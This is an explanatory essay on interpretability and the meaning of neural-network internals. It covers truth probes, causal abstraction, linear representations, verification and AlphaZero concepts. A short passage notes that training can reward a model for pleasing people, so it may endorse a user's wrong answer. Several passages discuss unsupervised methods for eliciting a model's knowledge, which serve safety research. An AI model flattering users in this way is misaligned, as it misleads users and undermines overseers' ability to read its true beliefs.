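Researchers who test a direction only on statements like the one about Paris can't tell the three readings apart. Testing it on the other statements does distinguish the readings, but only because we already know which of those statements are true. When nobody knows the answer to a question, researchers need a method that works without labels.

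Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one in 2023, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true. Call these p₊ and p₋. For each question, training tries to minimise

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning ½ to every statement. Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to meet both conditions.

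Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get the best possible score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if a question has an even number of letters, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. The two terms of the score would then be 0 for every question. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe on a model's activations can express them.

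The researchers ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, an older language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods had done well on the original prompts, but with the added words their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data, separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. So did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy.

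In a more realistic version, the prompt told the model what a character called Alice thought of the review, again at random. The methods learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The probes then classified a new text that Alice hadn't yet classified. When the text was about a company, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly still found the right topic.

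These results are mainly about search methods. In the Alice experiment, the activations contained information about both the review and Alice's opinion, and the methods found whichever was more prominent. A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments. The results therefore don't show that one direction meant both things at once.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a case closer to real indeterminacy in their own result. The direction that seemed to track Alice's opinion might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt, once as her view and once as the proposed answer. This much shallower property fits the film-review data equally well. Rewording the prompt so that Alice "loved the film" should distinguish the two readings, because it would keep her opinion the same but remove the repeated word. The company experiment is already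 some evidence against repetition as a general explanation, because there Alice hadn't stated a view on the text in question. But a probe could have produced that result by reversing its answer for companies.

Later work has made the problem look more serious in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran experiments on two Llama 3.1 models, replacing "Banana" with distractions that real data might contain. The experiments appear in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and are summarised in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*. Accuracy fell considerably when the distraction was whether a solution to a maths problem agreed with the user, but the tense of the sentences barely mattered. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about factual accuracy.

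Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined many probes, hoping one would track truth, and they used labelled examples from an easier task to guide the search. Combining probes avoided political leaning on the political statements but didn't solve the equivalent problem on a set of online comments, and no technique was reliable throughout. The researchers also mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods often assigned at least as much confidence to answers on the opinions as on the maths. One method, in which a model repeatedly relabels its own examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

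Researchers can make more progress when they have labels. Williams and colleagues report that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on new kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that a state that carries information about truth isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built more varied test sets and changed activations along their truth directions to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed that a state must be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to count as a belief. They treat these requirements as matters of degree. A state that represented "widely believed" instead of "true" would do fairly well on all four, and researchers would need cases like the bananas and the Great Wall to tell the two apart.

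### Fixing the meaning from outside

Philosophers who think that a network's units can have definite meanings can still accept that its internals are consistent with more than one meaning for a unit. Most of them look outside the internals for the facts that determine which meaning it has.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes a test similar to Freiesleben's, with a third condition. Part of a model must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. For the truth direction, a researcher would test whether a probe can read truth from it, whether changing it changes the model's answers, and whether the model answers wrongly when the direction misfires. She could then write that the direction represents whether a statement is true and that the model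 uses it to answer questions. The third condition prevents her from reinterpreting an error as a correct detection, as in the example of the cow at night. But if her test statements are true exactly when people believe them, "widely believed" also passes all three tests.

Training history offers another way to decide what an internal state means. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world if they carry information about those things and training selected them for doing so. They think fine-tuning on human preferences can provide the right kind of selection. The researcher could then write that the direction's function is to track truth, and that it malfunctions when it fires on a popular myth.

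However, a network's history may not be specific enough to determine what its internals mean. Frogs snap at flies, and natural selection favoured this because flies are food. But flies are also small, dark and moving, so it is hard to say whether the frog's detector is for food or for small, dark, moving things. Similarly, if human raters rewarded answers that convinced them, and most of those answers were true, then training selected for both convincing and true answers. If history does determine meaning, the units in two networks with identical weights could mean different things because the networks had different histories. A researcher who downloads a model without its training records might then be unable to find out what its units mean.

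In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever draw on theories in which the meaning of a person's words depends partly on history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. They think these theories can apply to AI once we remove the assumptions that fit only humans. Suppose developers train a probe on statements they have marked as true or false, then use it to flag falsehoods. Such an account gives us good reason to say the probe's output means "true", even if the probe sometimes labels myths as true. It is less clear that this shows anything about what the model's activations mean, since they existed before anyone attached a probe to them.

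### Attributing whole beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes the more ambitious target of identifying a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. By contrast, a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" names a thing but is not a claim about it. The hardest version of the task, which Chalmers calls thought logging, is to build a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time.

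A log would distinguish the rival readings of the truth direction by listing them as separate entries. One entry might record that the model gives probability 0.1 to the Great Wall being visible from the Moon, and another that it gives probability 0.8 to most people believing this. Reading a single direction could provide at most the probability, not the proposition. In the experiments on truth directions, the researchers supply the proposition by typing in a statement. A log would also have to identify propositions that nobody had typed in, and Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether and how models build whole propositions from representations of objects and properties.

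A model's beliefs and desires are also indeterminate, since different combinations of them can explain the same behaviour. A model that endorses a user's wrong answer may believe the answer, or it may have a goal of agreeing with the user. Philosophers following Donald Davidson recommend choosing the interpretation that makes a speaker mostly right and mostly rational. This is sensible when translating a stranger, who usually has no reason to mislead the translator. But training can reward a model for pleasing people, and an interpreter who takes such a model's statements as sincere may attribute beliefs to it that it doesn't have.

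## The view that meaning can be defined mathematically

Many interpretability researchers think that an internal concept can have an exact mathematical definition. Newman pointed out that almost anything can share a structure with anything else, so they think a definition should state precisely which mappings between a network and a concept count. With a good definition, they could check a network for a concept much the way you would check whether a list is sorted.

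Researchers have used mathematical definitions of meaning to find parts of networks that behave like steps in an algorithm or like the difference between "king" and "queen". These definitions work best for concepts that people had already formalised, such as sums. For a concept like "pedestrian", someone still has to supply the meaning from outside the mathematics.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

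Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c, and we want to know whether it first computes a + b and then adds c. We can't find out from its answers, because every correct way of adding gives the same total. Causal abstraction tests this by changing the computation partway through and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network computed a + b first.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) first defines an alignment between the network and the algorithm. For each variable in the algorithm, such as the intermediate sum a + b, the researcher picks a group of neurons and a rule that turns the group's activations into a value of the variable. No neuron can belong to two groups, and the researcher ignores any left over.

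*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of such a rule. Its hand-built network takes two pairs of inputs and determines whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Two of the network's neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. For inputs 5 and 3 the activations are 2 and 0, and for inputs 5 and 5 they are 0 and 0. The algorithm's variable "the first pair match" is therefore true exactly when the two activations are equal.

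An interchange intervention tests the alignment. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the chosen neurons. She then runs it on another input, the base, but replaces those neurons' activations with the recorded ones before the later layers run. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

If the base input is 1, 2, 3, the adding network normally outputs 6. If the source input is 4, 5, 6, a + b is 9 in the source run. Inserting that 9 into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

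But an output of 12 isn't enough to confirm the alignment. If the network instead adds b and c first, and the chosen neurons hold that sum, the swap inserts 11 and the output is 1 + 11, which is also 12. Repeating the swap with a different source can distinguish the two cases.

| What the chosen neurons hold | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 7, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
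| b + c | 12 | 28 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 31 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and measure how often the network and the algorithm then give the same output. This proportion is called the interchange intervention accuracy. If the two agree after 900 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower.

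In trained networks, separate groups of neurons often don't match the variables of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier researchers found no suitable groups in a network trained to compare pairs. Those researchers found a match after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations with a new set of perpendicular directions. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until swaps along the new directions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

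This is a success for the view. "The first pair match" has an exact definition, and researchers can locate it in the network and predict what happens when they change it. The definition has to include the location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions, but this agreement does not establish where the network represents each variable.

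### When the map does the computing

A rotation is only one way to redescribe a layer's activations, and the general definition of causal abstraction allows others. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map, we can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be arranged in a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
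- Every layer keeps all the information in the input, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they show that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition, if we ignore rounding.

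The adding network shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose the network adds b and c first. Since the layer keeps all the information in its input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover 1, 2, 3 from the base activations and 4, 5, 6 from the source activations. It can then pick activations that lead the remaining layers to output 12. The swap succeeds even though the network hasn't computed a + b, because the map has computed it instead.

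The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist. To see whether they could be learned in practice, the researchers trained reversible neural networks to act as maps. On the task of comparing pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were still random.

They also used a language task in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and uses that order to choose the recipient. With Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the researchers matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size they tried, with 100% accuracy. An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem's last condition isn't met. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them with the algorithm after training, although less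 accurately.

These maps worked on test sentences that weren't in the training data, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used new names. A map that captured how a model tracks the order of names should work for Priya and Tom as well as for Juana and Kristi. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that researchers should give more weight to whether a map generalises. Doing so would at least have exposed this false match.

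Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and there is some evidence that this helps. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before it had learned anything, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But this did not give the researchers a principled reason to prefer linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model.

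Linear maps can also miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. No linear map can separate the symbol from its position. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained language model that stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but one could exist. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss what a network computes, while unrestricted maps can find computations that it doesn't perform.

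### False matches with simple maps

Restricting the maps doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

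To see how a swap can combine the two, suppose the extra neuron's activation is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The verb direction has a strength of −0.5 for both, and the model outputs "are" only when this strength is positive. A direction halfway between the two, at 45 degrees to each, reads

(extra neuron + verb direction) / √2

Replacing this reading for "the man" with the reading for "the woman" adds 1 to both numbers. The number for the verb direction rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the output changes from "is" to "are". The model does not use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, although this result makes it look as if it does.

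Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can produce one if the layer has a direction that cleanly separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and if the inputs are clustered tightly enough. They proved a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. The model plausibly has a variable for carrying the one. If so, since 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, inserting the second sum's carry value into the first should change 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but Sutter and Yao's team obtained the right changes by adding a small linear adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates.

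But with those two dimensions removed from its activations, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with about 99.1% when two random dimensions were removed instead. The model therefore seems to depend very little on the supposed carry variable, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The geometry also looked wrong, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that moved the answer up or down by ten. The researchers also studied a real dependence, that of a verb on whether its subject is singular or plural. There, the same direction both separated singular subjects from plural ones and changed the verb.

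A supporter of the mathematical view can add such checks to the definition. They could also adopt a restriction from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot magnify activations. This would rule out a parasite feature that amplifies a small difference between inputs, but not the example above, which needs no amplification.

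A parasite feature is harder to define without relying on human concepts. By definition, its two directions must be causally independent, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues say they use "causally independent" informally. One of their conditions is that the directions should concern conceptually distinct features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. We know that these are distinct because we know English grammar. If researchers found two directions that they couldn't yet interpret, this condition wouldn't help them decide whether combining the two was legitimate.

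### Concepts as differences between words

Restricting causal abstraction to linear maps makes most sense if networks store concepts as directions. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch stated it precisely in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", which differ in sex.

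A language model has a list of numbers for every word it could output, and it computes another list for the text so far. It scores a possible next word by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. A concept has a linear representation among the output words if, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, subtracting the first word's list from the second's gives the same direction.

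Here is a made-up model with two numbers per word. "Roi" and "reine" are French for "king" and "queen".

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| king | 2 | 1 |
| queen | 2 | 3 |
| roi | 3 | 1 |
| reine | 3 | 3 |

Going from the male word to the female one adds (0, 2) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, 0) for both sexes. Suppose the list for the text so far is (1, 0.5). "King" then scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and "queen" scores 3.5. Language models convert scores to probabilities so that a word scoring 1 higher than another is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. "Queen" is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as "king", and "reine" is about 2.7 times as likely as "roi".

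We can use the same geometry to steer the model. If we add (0, 1) to the list for the text, "queen" scores 3 more than "king" and is about 20 times as likely. The addition doesn't change how likely French words are relative to their English counterparts. Park and colleagues proved general versions of both results, one about reading a concept from the activations and the other about changing it without changing unrelated concepts.

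They also had to decide how to measure angles. If we double the first number for every word and halve the first number for every text, all the scores stay the same, but the angle between "king" and "queen" changes. The model's behaviour therefore can't tell us which angles are the real ones. Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles so that concepts that can vary freely, such as sex and language, are perpendicular. To estimate such a measure, they replaced the usual product of two directions u and v with

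uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ records how the numbers vary together across the model's vocabulary. With a suitable measure of this kind, the direction for reading a concept from the output words and the direction for steering it in the text become the same. Experiments with the language model Llama 2 supported both the linear representations and the proposed geometry.

The mathematics describes much of how the concept behaves, but the concept's meaning comes entirely from the word pairs. Suppose someone chooses "actor" and "actress", "lion" and "lioness", and "prince" and "princess". The words in each pair differ in sex, but the second word also ends in "-ess". The resulting direction could stand for either difference. Adding "uncle" and "aunt" would help separate them, but we choose that pair because we already know what "female" means.

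Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that needs less human guidance. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers each concept that varied, but not the concepts' order or scale. It can recover human concepts such as sentiment if they change between the paired texts. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it won't recover either separately. To get a direction for sentiment alone, someone has to find texts in which sentiment changes and topic doesn't, which requires already understanding both.

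### Structure inside a list of numbers

A sum of directions can't represent everything a sentence means. If the activations for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of a direction for each word, they would be identical to those for "dogs chase cats". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks solve this problem by combining each item with a role, such as subject or object.

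Two letters are enough to show how this could work. Let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1). To encode a pair of letters, we multiply each letter's number by the list for its role and add the results:

- CA becomes 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (4, 2).
- AC becomes 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −2).

Neither number in (4, 2) stands for a letter, but we can recover both. Half the sum of the two numbers is 3, so the first letter is C, and half their difference is 1, so the second is A. In the general version, each item is also a list of numbers. The full formula is

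W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is an item, each r is its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

To test whether a network uses such a structure, McCoy and colleagues first choose the items and roles, then fit the formula to match the network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the real activations with the formula's results and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output. They found this kind of structure in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models.

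The researchers studied one of these models, GPT-OSS, more closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When they replaced its activations with those given by the formula, its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit the structure. When the model is given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", its activations contain "clever" in the role of an adjective describing the subject. When the researchers moved "clever" to the role of an adjective describing the object, the model behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

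The formula also worked for new combinations of word and role. In one test, the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still gave a good approximation when "scientist" was the subject. This is hard to explain if the model stores each combination as a separate concept.

These results bear on the open question of whether models build whole propositions from simpler representations. They are good evidence that part of a sentence's meaning, who did what to whom, has a mathematical form inside these models. But the researchers supplied the items and the roles, and most of the items in this example are English words. The formula shows where "doctor" goes in the sentence but doesn't help decide whether a dentist or a person with a PhD is a doctor.

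### Properties that mention no concepts

Engineers who want guarantees about a network often avoid the question of what its units mean. In formal verification, they state a property in mathematical language and use a program to prove that the network has it, or to find an input for which it fails. The most common property for image classifiers is robustness. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, robustness requires

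f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

In words, the label must not change as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

One way to prove this is to track ranges instead of single values. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − y) must have an activation between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each output. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the model must give the right label to all of the infinitely many images within the input ranges.

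Robustness is useful, but it doesn't require the labels to be correct. A network that labels every image "lamp post" is perfectly robust. Even if engineers start from a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian", the proof covers only images that are nearly identical to it, pixel by pixel, so it doesn't cover a photograph of the same pedestrian a step further to the left.

Engineers can verify more about a network when its inputs already have meanings. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The inputs included the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so "directly ahead and approaching" could be specified as ranges of numbers. The researchers could then try to prove that the network never issues a no-conflict advisory in that situation. Nobody can write similar ranges of pixel values for "a pedestrian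 is crossing".

### A second network as the judge

Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider proposed a way around this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They allow a specification to include another neural network. To state that a car must stop at stop signs, an engineer can train a separate network g to recognise the signs, and then require that

for every image x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake"

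where f is the network that controls the car. This is a formal specification, because g is a mathematical function like any other, and existing verification programs can in principle check it.

A proof of this property would establish a relation between two networks. If g doesn't recognise signs that are half covered in snow, the property places no requirement on f for those images, so the proof could succeed even if the car doesn't stop. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the program may report a failure when the car rightly keeps going. Because the property covers every possible image, the program may also report meaningless patterns of pixels that g happens to classify as stop signs.

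Ravi Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use a more general judge. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, and it gives similar lists of numbers to an image and a text that match. Mangal and colleagues fit a map from the activations of an image classifier to those of CLIP. They can then compare an image with a word such as "metallic" and check properties such as

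if the classifier's label is "truck", then "metallic" matches the image better than "ears"

This lets engineers write specifications in ordinary words without training a new network for each concept. But in these specifications, "metallic" means whatever CLIP associates with the word. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI, which built CLIP, attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and the model classified it as an iPod. CLIP could similarly score a picture of the written word "metallic" as a closer match to "metallic" than to "ears". The map to CLIP adds another source of error, since it only approximates the relation between the two models.

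Verifying the judge too would require a specification of what it should count as a stop sign or as metallic. If another network supplies that specification, the same question arises about its concepts. Engineers can accept a judge that has done well on many labelled photographs, and this may be good enough in practice. They would then be relying on the people who labelled the photographs and hoping that the judge does equally well on unlabelled images.

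### Where the meanings come from

Causal abstraction needs no second network, but it also depends on meanings that someone supplies. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a child who sees two pairs of pictures and answers yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. If she follows the algorithm described earlier, one of her internal states might mean "those two faces have the same expression". They can give the state this meaning because they assume from the start that the inputs represent faces and the output represents yes or no. If the inputs represented flags instead, the same state in the same algorithm would mean that two flags are the same.

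What counts as a mistake also depends on which algorithm the network is compared with. Suppose the adding network works perfectly except that it treats a + b as 14 whenever it is really 13. It makes mistakes when compared with (a + b) + c, but it exactly implements an algorithm that adds a and b, changes the sum to 14 if it is 13, and then adds c.

Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that we can say an internal state misrepresents something only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network less accurately. They suggest that ordinary addition might be preferable because it is simpler and may lead to better predictions. We might also prefer it if a larger system treats the wrong totals as errors and corrects them. These reasons are sensible, but they are not part of the definition of causal abstraction.

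The interpreter of an adding network has little else to decide, because numbers and addition already have formal definitions. Researchers can then use causal abstraction to state exactly what a unit means, and test that statement with as many swaps as they like. For a pedestrian detector, they could use the same method to find the unit whose value determines whether the car brakes, but the engineers would still have to decide whether that unit should respond to a man on a scooter or a child in a pram.

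## The view that machine concepts have no human words

On this view, a unit in a pedestrian detector has a definite meaning, but engineers may struggle to state it because the network sorts images in a way that no human language has a word for. The best evidence comes from chess, where a program seems to use ideas that world champions didn't have but could partly learn from examples. There is much less evidence for concepts that people could never learn.

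### From opacity to missing words

Jenna Burrell gave an early version of the argument in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Some algorithms are opaque because companies keep them secret or because most people can't read code. Burrell argued that machine learning adds a kind of opacity that remains even for an expert with full access. It comes from a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret meaning. For example, a person might describe a handwritten 7 as a horizontal bar on top of a slanted line, but nothing in training requires a network that recognises digits to divide the task into bars, ovals and lines.

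In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned. He was mainly concerned with science, where a network might, for example, find a pattern in particle collisions that accurately predicts new ones. If physicists have no concept for the pattern, they can use the predictions but can't explain them until someone forms the concept.

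Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that researchers coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that have no human words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect differences even where the two seem to agree. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the neuron's concept its own name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

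One objection to this view is that we could describe any machine concept by combining existing words. Its proponents concede that this may be possible, but reply that the description could be long and cumbersome. If we replaced "house" with a description every time, for example, we would find it hard to form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

This concession makes the view more plausible but less dramatic. If a new word only abbreviates a description, existing words could already state its meaning, and the new word just saves time. A beginner can learn the chess term "fork" from the sentence "one piece attacks two others at once". Other words are hard to learn without examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly a warm and cosy sociability, which translations capture only in part. The view adds something new about networks if their concepts are at least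 this hard to explain. In that case, coining a word is easier than learning what it means.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for chess concepts that people lacked, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

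The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each one, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and another that it rated clearly lower. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that involved as few neurons as possible and was stronger at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for a direction that was weaker along the preferred line.

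One such comparison leaves many candidate concepts. Suppose three neurons have activations 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 1, 5 and 4 on the rejected one. The first neuron alone separates the two lines, but so does the third with a negative weight. The researchers therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

The researchers used two filters to discard directions that were useless or familiar. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected more positions in which it separated the preferred line of play from a rejected one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that remained,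 training on the concept's own positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Some that passed may still match ideas that grandmasters considered and rejected, since their games show only the moves they played.

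Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, nearly always with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

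| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and puzzles vary in difficulty. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Training on random positions controlled for this in the student networks, but the grandmasters had no equivalent control.

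The puzzles also show how much chess vocabulary can describe. In one, a grandmaster developed his bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king's position, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. White would be lost after the same sacrifice if the pawn had not advanced.

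Anyone who plays chess can follow that explanation, but it is much harder to say what the puzzle has in common with another one for the same concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of his own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but that description would fit a great deal of good chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, so he may have learned something from the examples that the description leaves out. But the direction could also combine several familiar ideas that happen to help in the same positions, in which case a new word for it would have no single meaning.

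AlphaZero also has many concepts that people have words for. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts, although it was trained without any human games.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50–65% in a deep layer. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". A simpler explanation is that the later layers keep only the information needed to choose a move. Failing to detect a human concept in a layer doesn't show that the layer contains a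 non-human one.

### Training a new word into a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal to coin words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a small version of Gemma, an openly available language model from Google. They first gave the word the same embedding (the model's list of numbers for a word) as an unrelated word such as "single", then trained only the new word's embedding.

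To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, they added "Give me a ___ answer" to 700 questions, with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with one-sentence answers. Training adjusted the embedding to make these answers more likely and the model's usual answers less likely. The researchers then measured how much of the difference between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the new word produced:

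(result with the new word − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would score (22 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 50%. The trained word scored 98%. Across seven concepts, including flattery and deliberately wrong answers, the average score was 92%.

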